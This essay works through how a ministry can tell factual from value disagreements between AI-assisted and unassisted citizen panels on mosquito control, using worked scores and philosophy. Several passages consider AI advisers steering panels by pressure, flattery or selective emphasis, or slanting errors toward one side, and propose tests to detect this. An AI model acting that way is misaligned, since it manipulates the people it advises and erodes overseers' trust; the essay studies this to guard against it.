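Suppose a panel member gives species a weight of 0.8 and deaths a weight of 0.2, and the probability of spread is 0.2. Waiting then scores 90 and release scores 71.2. The analyst asks her why ten insect species matter four times as much to her as 20,000 lives.

She replies that these insects pollinate crops. She thinks that losing all ten species would create a 25% chance of a famine that kills 300,000 people, an expected loss of 75,000 lives, and that losing fewer would carry a proportionally smaller risk. She also values the insects for their own sake, about as much as 5,000 lives. The total of 80,000 is four times the 20,000 deaths that release could avert, and she based her weights on that ratio.

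An entomologist then shows her that other insects pollinate the same crops, and she concludes that there is no real risk of famine. The ten species are now worth 5,000 lives to her, a quarter of 20,000, so her weights become 0.2 on species and 0.8 on deaths. Release now wins by 92.8 to 60. (It would have won as soon as she put the chance of famine below about 7.6%.)

A swap test using her original answers would have indicated a difference in values, although most of the weight she gave insects came from a mistaken belief about crops. The table should have listed famine deaths separately, so that the weight on species covered only what she valued about the insects themselves.

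The analyst can go on to ask the member why ten species are worth 5,000 lives. If she hopes scientists will find medicines in them, her answer depends on another factual belief. If she thinks it is simply wrong to wipe out a species, that may be a basic judgement.

Finding a belief behind a weight helps only if someone can check the belief. Entomologists can investigate her belief about pollination now. If she had instead feared that the loss would destabilise the region's ecosystem in 500 years, that forecast would be hard to check, so tracing her weight to it would help little.

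### Brandt's test

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a more demanding test of what people want. Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that Brandt defined "good" as what it is rational to desire. A desire is rational if the person would have it after "cognitive psychotherapy", in which she repeatedly and vividly pictures all the available information that could affect it. The information comes from science, public evidence and logic, and the process involves no appeal to values.

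Suppose a panel member gives insects almost no weight because a wasp stung her when she was four. Her dislike may fade if she repeatedly pictures the harmless beetles that are actually at risk, and Brandt would then say it had been irrational. If it survived everything she could learn, he would have to call it rational, however odd it seemed.

*Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that this confuses conditioning with reasoning. Undoing a childhood association may make someone's desires psychologically healthier, but it doesn't follow that she had a bad reason before and has a good one now.

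Brandt's test also counts information as relevant if it affects the desire, even if it gives her no reason to change. Watching a film of children with malaria fifty times would probably raise the weight she gives to deaths, and watching a film of a dying forest fifty times might raise the weight she gives to insects. The test needs some way to separate the effect of learning something from the effect of repetition.

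Nobody can take in all the relevant information. An AI adviser could come closer than most people to presenting it fully and vividly, but whoever chose the order and the images would strongly influence the result. The ministry could try a modest version by showing half the panel the material on malaria first and the other half the material on insects first. If the two halves' average weights were close after both had seen everything, that would be some evidence that the information mattered more than the presentation. If the averages stayed far apart, the ministry couldn't call either one the panel's informed weight.

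### Are there moral facts?

What it means for a weight to be mistaken depends partly on metaethics, the philosophical study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Mongin notes that philosophers have long disagreed about whether evaluations can be true or false.

If there are moral facts, a weight can be wrong even if it is stable, consistent and fully informed. A society that gave no weight to the suffering of foreigners would be making a mistake, even if all its members were content with that weight. But a weight is hard to check against moral facts, because there is no agreed way to detect them and people who believe in them disagree about what they are.

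Other philosophers think moral judgements express emotions or preferences, not knowledge. *Facts and Values in the Human Sciences* mentions an argument for this view based on people who seem to agree on a very wide range of facts but still disagree about morality. Sen's point weakens that argument, because such people may still disagree about a fact nobody has thought to ask about.

If there are no moral facts, a member can still make a mistake by her own standards. Her weights may contradict each other, depend on a false belief, or lead to conclusions she can't accept. These are errors that an analyst can actually look for. So the view that leaves fewer ways for a weight to be wrong also makes its errors easier to find. (There are positions in between. Some relativists, for example, judge values by the practices of a society, so a weight could be mistaken by that society's standards even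 if the member was happy with it.)

Suppose a member's weight on deaths falls from 0.50 to 0.42 after she talks to an AI adviser. If the adviser had falsely told her that malaria rarely kills children, she would have a reason to reconsider on either view. If the adviser told her only true things and she found she cared more about insects than she had realised, the two views lead to different questions.

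Someone who believes in moral facts would ask whether 0.42 is closer to the right weight than 0.50, and therefore whether the adviser is a reliable guide to morality. The ministry can't test the adviser's reliability the way it tests forecasters, because it has no moral seed questions with undisputed answers. The change in weight could be moral progress or corruption, and the member's satisfaction with it wouldn't show which.

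Someone who doesn't believe in moral facts would ask whether the member endorses the change by her own standards, knowing how it came about. But the conversation may have changed those standards too. If she used to distrust any conclusion she reached under pressure, and the adviser persuaded her that pressure is harmless, she will now approve a change she would once have rejected. The ministry could ask members beforehand what kinds of influence they would accept, then ask them to judge any change against those answers. This would help on either view, because people who believe in moral facts also have reason to distrust a change that came from pressure or flattery.

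### Four cases

Both facts and weights can be checkable or not, so the ministry could face any of these four cases:

| | Checkable before the decision | Not checkable before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Hybrids with a related species are sterile | The drive will not reach another species within ten years of release |
| Weight | 0.8 on insects, because losing them would cause a famine | 0.2 on insects, because wiping out a species is wrong in itself |

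The weight in the bottom right cell could fail a consistency test, but if it passes, the ministry has no agreed way to show that it is wrong. The ministry can do more about the weight in the bottom left cell than about the forecast in the top right cell, because that weight depends on a belief about famine that an entomologist can examine this month. The forecast will remain uncertain until years after the mosquitoes are released.

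## What each kind of divergence shows and how to resolve it

The two panels that disagreed about spraying mosquito pools differ in both beliefs and weights. The swap test suggests that the ministry should look into the beliefs first. If the assisted panel's facts are right, both panels' weights favour spraying, so the difference in weights doesn't affect the decision. If the unassisted panel's facts are right, its weights favour waiting while the assisted panel's weights still narrowly favour spraying, so the panels would still disagree, but only because of their weights.

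The panels disagree about how spraying would affect deaths and insects, and the disagreement about insects has more effect on the recommendation. If the unassisted panel adopted only the assisted panel's estimate for insects, its margin for spraying would rise from −0.06 to 0.04 and it would recommend spraying. If it adopted only the estimate for deaths, its margin would rise to −0.03 and it would still recommend waiting.

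### A check that both panels can accept

A study that one side commissions often fails to convince the other. MIT Science Impact's *Joint Fact-Finding* describes how each party in an environmental dispute uses the data that suit its position and discounts the rest. *A Dialogue, Not a Diatribe* (Karl, Susskind and Wallace, 2007) gives an example from 1739, when Philadelphia residents petitioned to stop tanneries from dumping waste in a creek. Benjamin Franklin wrote about the health risks and wanted the tanneries to move. The industry's experts replied that moving would disrupt trade, and that a more scientific plan would let the tanneries regulate themselves.

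Karl and colleagues recommend joint fact-finding, in which the people affected by a decision work with scientists and officials to choose the questions, the methods and the researchers. The participants first work out what is at stake and whether the procedure suits the dispute. If it does, they plan the work, define precise questions, agree on how they will use the answers, and review preliminary results before anyone makes a final decision.

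At a minimum, the procedure requires that every key group have a representative, that the participants choose a neutral professional to run the discussions, and that the authority in charge accept a written statement of the participants' conclusions. The authority can depart from their recommendations, but it is accountable for doing so.

One of their cases is a flood-control project on the Guadalupe River in San Jose, California. In 1996, a conservation district threatened to sue because it thought the plans to limit environmental damage did not meet the terms of the project's permit. The district, two fishing groups and the project's sponsors began negotiating the next year. The sponsors paid for the facilitators, but a contract made them answerable to everyone. Some participants were engineers and others knew mainly about policy, so the group nominated experts to a subcommittee. The subcommittee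 identified where scientists agreed and disagreed about water temperature and how much water the channel could carry.

The ministry's panels could similarly agree on which pools to test, which insects to count and when to count them. They should also write down what result would change their recommendations. The unassisted body currently expects harm to insects of 0.4. If it kept its own estimate for deaths, it would switch to spraying once it expected harm below 0.28, so the assisted body's estimate of 0.2 doesn't have to be exactly right for the unassisted body to change its recommendation.

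The evidence for joint fact-finding is weaker than these examples suggest, because Karl and colleagues chose them as successes and say other attempts have gone less well. The method also depends on people trusting the results. Schenk, Roston and colleagues describe a project on the Occoquan Reservoir in Virginia, a major source of drinking water where salt is building up. Local organisations and researchers repeatedly choose studies and interpret the results together, but Schenk and colleagues list declining trust in scientific information as a difficulty.

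### When the check favours the assisted body

Suppose the joint study finds that spraying harms insects about as much as the assisted panel expected. This is some evidence that the AI advisers improved the panel's beliefs, but when two panels disagree about a number, one will usually be closer to the truth, so a single success could easily be luck. It is also weak evidence about the advisers' other claims.

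The ministry should now give the study to the unassisted body, preferably without the assisted body's recommendation, and ask it to deliberate again. Members who saw that recommendation might defer to the panel that turned out to be right. Each member would privately record new beliefs, weights and a recommendation. The unassisted body's own weights, combined with the assisted body's facts, favor spraying by 0.07, so the unassisted body should reach the assisted body's recommendation without changing its values.

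If the unassisted body still recommends waiting, the members' new answers will help show whether they rejected the study, changed their weights, or have a reason for waiting that isn't in the table.

People may also dislike reversing a recommendation they have already made. The ministry could test for this by giving the study to a new unassisted panel. If the new panel recommends spraying and the original one doesn't, the original panel's reluctance may come more from its earlier position than from the evidence.

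The ministry can decide about spraying without resolving the remaining difference in weights. It should keep the figures, though, because the difference could matter in a later decision, such as whether to spray a nature reserve.

### When the check favours the unassisted body

The opposite result would show that the assisted body relied on a mistake, possibly one made by its advisers. The unassisted body may also have known something the advisers didn't. Amengual, in *Incorporating Local Knowledge into Joint Fact Finding*, argues that fact-finding must include local knowledge as well as expert research, since people without formal expertise have often made large contributions. A rice farmer on the unassisted panel might know that the pools fill with dragonfly larvae every spring, while the advisers relied on studies of pools in a drier region.

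Correcting the assisted body's facts would reduce its margin for spraying from 0.14 to 0.02. The two panels would still make different recommendations, but the assisted body's margin would be so small that asking its members for their weights again might reverse its recommendation.

The ministry should look for other mistakes before it relies on the assisted body's other conclusions. Suppose independent experts check a random sample of the advisers' claims and find eight errors, all of which make spraying look better. If the errors were independent and equally likely to favour either side, all eight would favour the same side less than 1% of the time. This pattern would be good evidence of a slant, unless several errors came from one faulty study.

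The assisted body should then deliberate again with the corrected facts, and the analyst should ask for its weights as well as its beliefs. Its members may have decided how much they cared about insects while believing that insects were in little danger. If the analyst only gives them a new number for the table, any effect of that false belief on their weights will remain.

### When nobody can check the facts in time

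Suppose only a full field trial could settle the effect on insects, and it would end after the mosquito season. The disagreement shows that at least one panel is wrong, but not which one. The ministry might assign a 50% probability that the assisted body is right about the facts, or a different probability if one panel did better on test questions with known answers.

At 50%, the unassisted body's weights give spraying an expected margin of 0.5 × 0.07 − 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.005, which is almost a tie. A quick laboratory test might help even if it were less reliable than the field trial. If it identifies the right set of facts 80% of the time, a result favouring the assisted body's facts would raise the margin to 0.044, and the ministry would spray. The opposite result would lower the margin to −0.034, and the ministry would wait. The two results are equally likely and waiting scores zero, so the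 expected score with the test is 0.5 × 0.044 = 0.022. The test is therefore worth 0.022 − 0.005 = 0.017.

If the range for deaths averted runs from 0 to 1,000, a gain of 0.017 is worth about 57 averted deaths to the unassisted body. The ministry could compare that figure with the expected harm from a few weeks' delay.

However, the test has no value under the assisted body's weights, because spraying comes out ahead whatever the result. Two panels can therefore agree on how uncertain the facts are but disagree about whether to investigate them. The assisted body may see a proposed test as a stalling tactic, even if the unassisted body sincerely wants to know the answer.

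#### Looking for an option that survives both sets of facts

A better option may remove the need to know who is right. Suppose the ministry could use a bacterial insecticide that kills mosquito larvae but few other insects. Both panels expect it to do 0.1 worse than waiting on insects and 0.1 worse on cost. On deaths, the unassisted body expects it to do 0.3 better than waiting, and the assisted body expects 0.4. The margins over waiting are then:

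| | Ordinary spraying | Bacterial insecticide |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted body | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| Unassisted weights, assisted beliefs | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Assisted weights, unassisted beliefs | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Assisted body | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The bacterial insecticide beats waiting in every row. It is never more than 0.04 below the best option, while ordinary spraying can be 0.08 below and waiting 0.14 below. Both panels would still prefer the insecticide to waiting if they exchanged beliefs, so their agreement wouldn't be spurious.

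Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, discuss AI systems that would help people find plans like this when they can't resolve their differences in beliefs or values. They warn that people who can always find an acceptable plan may have less reason to settle the facts, so their beliefs could become less accurate over time. For example, if the ministry chose the bacterial insecticide, people might not bother to finish the field trial. The ministry could avoid this by paying for the trial from the same budget and letting the permission to spray expire when the results are due.

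#### Is delay a neutral choice?

The unassisted body recommended waiting for the field trial, so a delay would side with that body, even though it looks like a compromise. If a ministry waits whenever two panels disagree, it will always side with the panel that opposes action.

Delay is easier to justify when acting is irreversible and the ministry can learn something by waiting. Releasing a gene drive is irreversible, whereas the ministry can stop spraying next year. In the gene-drive example, with equal weights and a 0.3 probability of spread, release scores 78 and waiting five years scores 75.

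Suppose a one-year study could settle whether the drive spreads, and a year's delay would reduce the score for a successful release by 4 points, from 90 to 86. The ministry would release after a favourable result and wait after an unfavourable one, for an expected score of 0.7 × 86 + 0.3 × 75 = 82.7. It should therefore do the study first, even though immediate release beats a five-year wait. The study would stop being worthwhile if the delay reduced the score for a successful release by more than about 10.7 points. A delay without a study would only postpone the benefits of release.

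### When a factual belief explains the weights

If two panels weight consequences differently because they hold different factual beliefs, that is evidence that the consequence table is incomplete. Suppose the AI advisers told the assisted panel that pond insects return within two years of spraying, while the unassisted panel assumed they never do. If this is the only reason the panels' weights on deaths and insects differ, the ministry can treat the disagreement as factual.

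Finding out whether the insects return could produce agreement either way. If they do, the unassisted body should adopt the assisted body's weights, and both would favour spraying even with the unassisted body's first-season estimates. If they don't, the assisted body should adopt the unassisted body's weights, and both would favour waiting with those same estimates. The analyst should then change the table to show how many insects would be present after ten years, so that the weights no longer include a hidden forecast.

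Disagreements outside such panels can have the same structure. Koçak and colleagues compare Sam Altman's optimism about AI and jobs with Ray Dalio's view that automation calls for an emergency plan. Using language models, they traced the disagreement to two causal questions, including whether displaced workers would find new jobs without help from policy, and two evaluative ones, including whether the change justified urgent action.

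Koçak and colleagues suggest research for causal disagreements and negotiation for disagreements about values. But someone may see no urgency because they expect displaced workers to recover on their own, which is a factual belief. Before anyone tries to negotiate a compromise between Altman's and Dalio's values, it would make sense to ask them both how urgent action would be if workers did not recover.

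This remedy fails if the belief is merely a justification for the weight. The unassisted body might learn that pond insects return, accept it and still give them a weight of 0.5. The remaining difference then doesn't depend on that belief, so the analyst has to look for another belief that explains it or conclude that the panels may have different values.

### When nothing factual explains the weights

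Suppose the unassisted body turns out to be right about the facts, the analyst finds no belief that explains the weights, and the assisted body still gives more weight to deaths and less to insects than the unassisted body does. This difference has three plausible readings.

The advisers may have given the assisted panel a moral insight, perhaps by helping members notice that they had been discounting deaths in remote villages. They may instead have steered the panel through pressure, flattery or selective emphasis. Or the panels may have reached different but equally reasonable values. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "reasonable pluralism" for the continuing disagreement about fundamental values among free people who reason carefully, none of whom need be mistaken.

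The ministry can't distinguish these readings by comparing the two original panels. It would need new panels and some variation in the advice:

| Test | Moral insight | Steering | Reasonable pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct some advisers to argue for insects instead | Weights still tend to move towards deaths | Weights follow the adviser | No consistent movement |
| Give an unassisted panel the reasons on paper | Its weights move towards deaths | Its weights move much less | Some members move and others don't |
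| Ask again after several months | The change lasts | The change may fade | Differences remain in both groups |
| Compare many assisted and unassisted panels | A consistent difference | A difference that varies with the adviser | As much variation within each group as between them |

These predictions are tendencies, and several of the tests can mislead. A manipulative argument can still persuade people when written down, and its effect can last. Advisers from different companies may also push people in the same direction because the companies trained them on similar text, so agreement among them is weaker evidence of insight than it looks. More than one reading can be true at once, for example if an adviser makes a good point and then exaggerates it.

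#### Why an idealised panel can't settle it

Asking what the members would care about if they knew everything relevant and had thought it through may not give a single authoritative answer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that it can, although he finds this account of values attractive.

His main difficulty is deciding which process of reflection counts as ideal. Full information doesn't settle how to weigh conflicting values. As with Brandt's test, the result may also depend on the order in which someone learns things. If a person's present preferences determine the process, she may be torn between several processes, and she can't be wrong about which one to use. If her idealised preferences determine it, the definition is circular.

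Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel would turn her into an egoist, although the novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. She might regard it as brainwashing beforehand, but after reading it she would think it had shown her a better way to live. A conversation with an AI adviser could change a panel member's value weights in the same way, so the member's later endorsement of the new weights is only weak evidence of insight.

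He also considers whether influence is suspect when it would have worked whatever its content. The test with reversed instructions measures whether influence works this way. But people become attached to whichever town they grew up in, and few would call that attachment illegitimate. Weights that follow the adviser are therefore evidence of steering, but not proof.

Carlsmith still sees some use for idealised selves. Many idealised versions of a person might reject some of the same values, and the person can treat them as advisers while still making the choice herself. For the ministry, reflection may therefore rule out giving human deaths no weight, but it probably can't determine whether the right weight is 0.3 or 0.4.

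#### What to do about the remaining difference

The remedy depends on which reading the evidence supports. If it points to steering, the ministry should go back to the weights that members recorded before they received advice, or recruit another panel if nobody recorded them. If it points to insight, the unassisted body should hear the argument and decide whether it is convincing. If it points to reasonable pluralism, no further investigation will identify the correct weights, and the ministry needs a fair way to choose.

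It should first look for an option that both sets of weights support. With the unassisted body's facts, both panels would choose the bacterial insecticide, so they could agree without changing their weights.

If no such option exists, the panels could bargain. Suppose the ministry offered to restore ponds elsewhere if it sprayed, which would improve the result for insects by 0.2 and worsen it for cost by 0.1. With the unassisted body's facts, this package would beat waiting by 0.02 under the unassisted weights and by 0.08 under the assisted weights, so both panels should prefer it.

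But the unassisted body would like the ponds even more without the spraying, at a margin of 0.08. It has a reason to accept the package only if the ministry won't restore the ponds separately, so the outcome of bargaining depends on what happens if the talks fail. It is also doubtful whether recruited citizens have the authority to make concessions for everyone else.

Koçak and colleagues mention another response to differences in values, moral reframing, which appeals to values the listener already holds. The ministry should be cautious about letting an AI adviser use it, because a panel that gave in might have been steered, which is what the ministry was trying to rule out.

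Voting settles the matter without persuading anyone, but someone has to decide who votes. With the unassisted body's facts, averaging the two panels' weights would give spraying a margin of −0.02, so the ministry would wait. The assisted body's weights would need more than 75% of the influence to change that result. Counting both panels equally would also give the AI advisers some influence over the result if they had steered the assisted body. It might be better for an elected body to choose the weights within stated ranges after seeing both panels' reasons.

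No matter who votes, the ministry should choose the rule before it knows which side the rule would favour. Critch and Krueger make a similar point about companies, whose directors can agree on standard bylaws for settling disputes before any arise.

### Who decides what counts as a fact?

Whoever sorts a disagreement into facts and values has power, because the sorting determines who decides each question. If the ministry sends factual questions to scientists and puts value questions to a vote, people who expect to lose the vote have a motive to call their objection factual. Mostashari notes that the National Environmental Policy Act gave science a pre-eminent role in US environmental decisions through impact assessments. Under such a system, someone who simply thinks a wetland is worth preserving may have more success challenging a fish count than arguing for the wetland's value.

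Using AI to sort disagreements would not remove this power, because whoever writes the models' instructions can influence the results. In the podcast study, Koçak and colleagues rewrote the instructions over many rounds, and they say that applying the method to other debates would require the same work. The two models agreed on exactly which claims conflicted in only 55% to 60% of cases.

The researchers made a rule for the few labels that didn't fit the study's categories. It classifies a disagreement about whether evidence is good enough to justify a belief as evaluative. A ministry that followed this rule might hold a vote on whether cage trials reliably show what would happen in wetlands, when it would do better to ask people who know how such trials can go wrong.

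The danger is greater if the AI adviser sorts the disagreement into facts and values, because it would be judging its own influence. It could present a mistaken forecast as a difference in values, which nobody would then check, or present steering the group as correcting a factual error. Critch and Krueger imagine an AI moderator that could notice a possible bias in a committee member and recommend that the member withdraw from the decision. Such a moderator could be useful, but it could also remove the person most likely to object. Critch and Krueger warn that moderators who push too hard for agreement could produce groupthink, and that research on changing beliefs could help people manipulate them.

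The ministry can limit this power without finding a perfectly neutral sorter. Each panel could sort the disagreement separately, and the ministry could publish both versions with all the numbers in the swap test, so that anyone can repeat the calculation. Where the panels disagree about a label, the ministry can often ask scientists to check the underlying belief and then ask voters about whatever remains. These safeguards work less well against the analyst's earlier choices, such as which criteria to include, which is a good reason to let the panels challenge the table before anyone fills it in.

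### Does the source matter if the process was sound?

Another objection is that the ministry should worry about how the panels deliberated instead of why they disagreed. If members heard the relevant evidence, could speak freely and weren't manipulated, their recommendation deserves respect whether it came from unusual beliefs or unusual weights. If the process was corrupt, the ministry shouldn't trust the recommendation even if it is right. Karl and colleagues hold a related view, that the credibility and legitimacy of research depend on who gathers the information and how.

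But investigating the source of the disagreement is one way to find out whether the process was sound. An adviser's errors may all favour one side, or members' weights may shift with whatever the adviser argues, and someone watching a polite, orderly discussion might not notice either problem. Two sound processes can also produce opposite recommendations, and the ministry can't choose between them just by knowing that both processes were sound.

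The objection is more convincing for weights than for facts. Rawls contrasted a criminal trial with a fair gamble. A trial can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person, because there is a fact about who committed the crime. In a fair gamble, the correct winner is simply whoever wins. The harm to insects is a matter of fact, like guilt, so even an excellent deliberation can get it wrong, and the ministry should check it when it can. If two panels still weigh insects and lives differently after every test, there is no agreed answer to check their weights against, and a fair procedure is most of what the ministry can offer the losing side.
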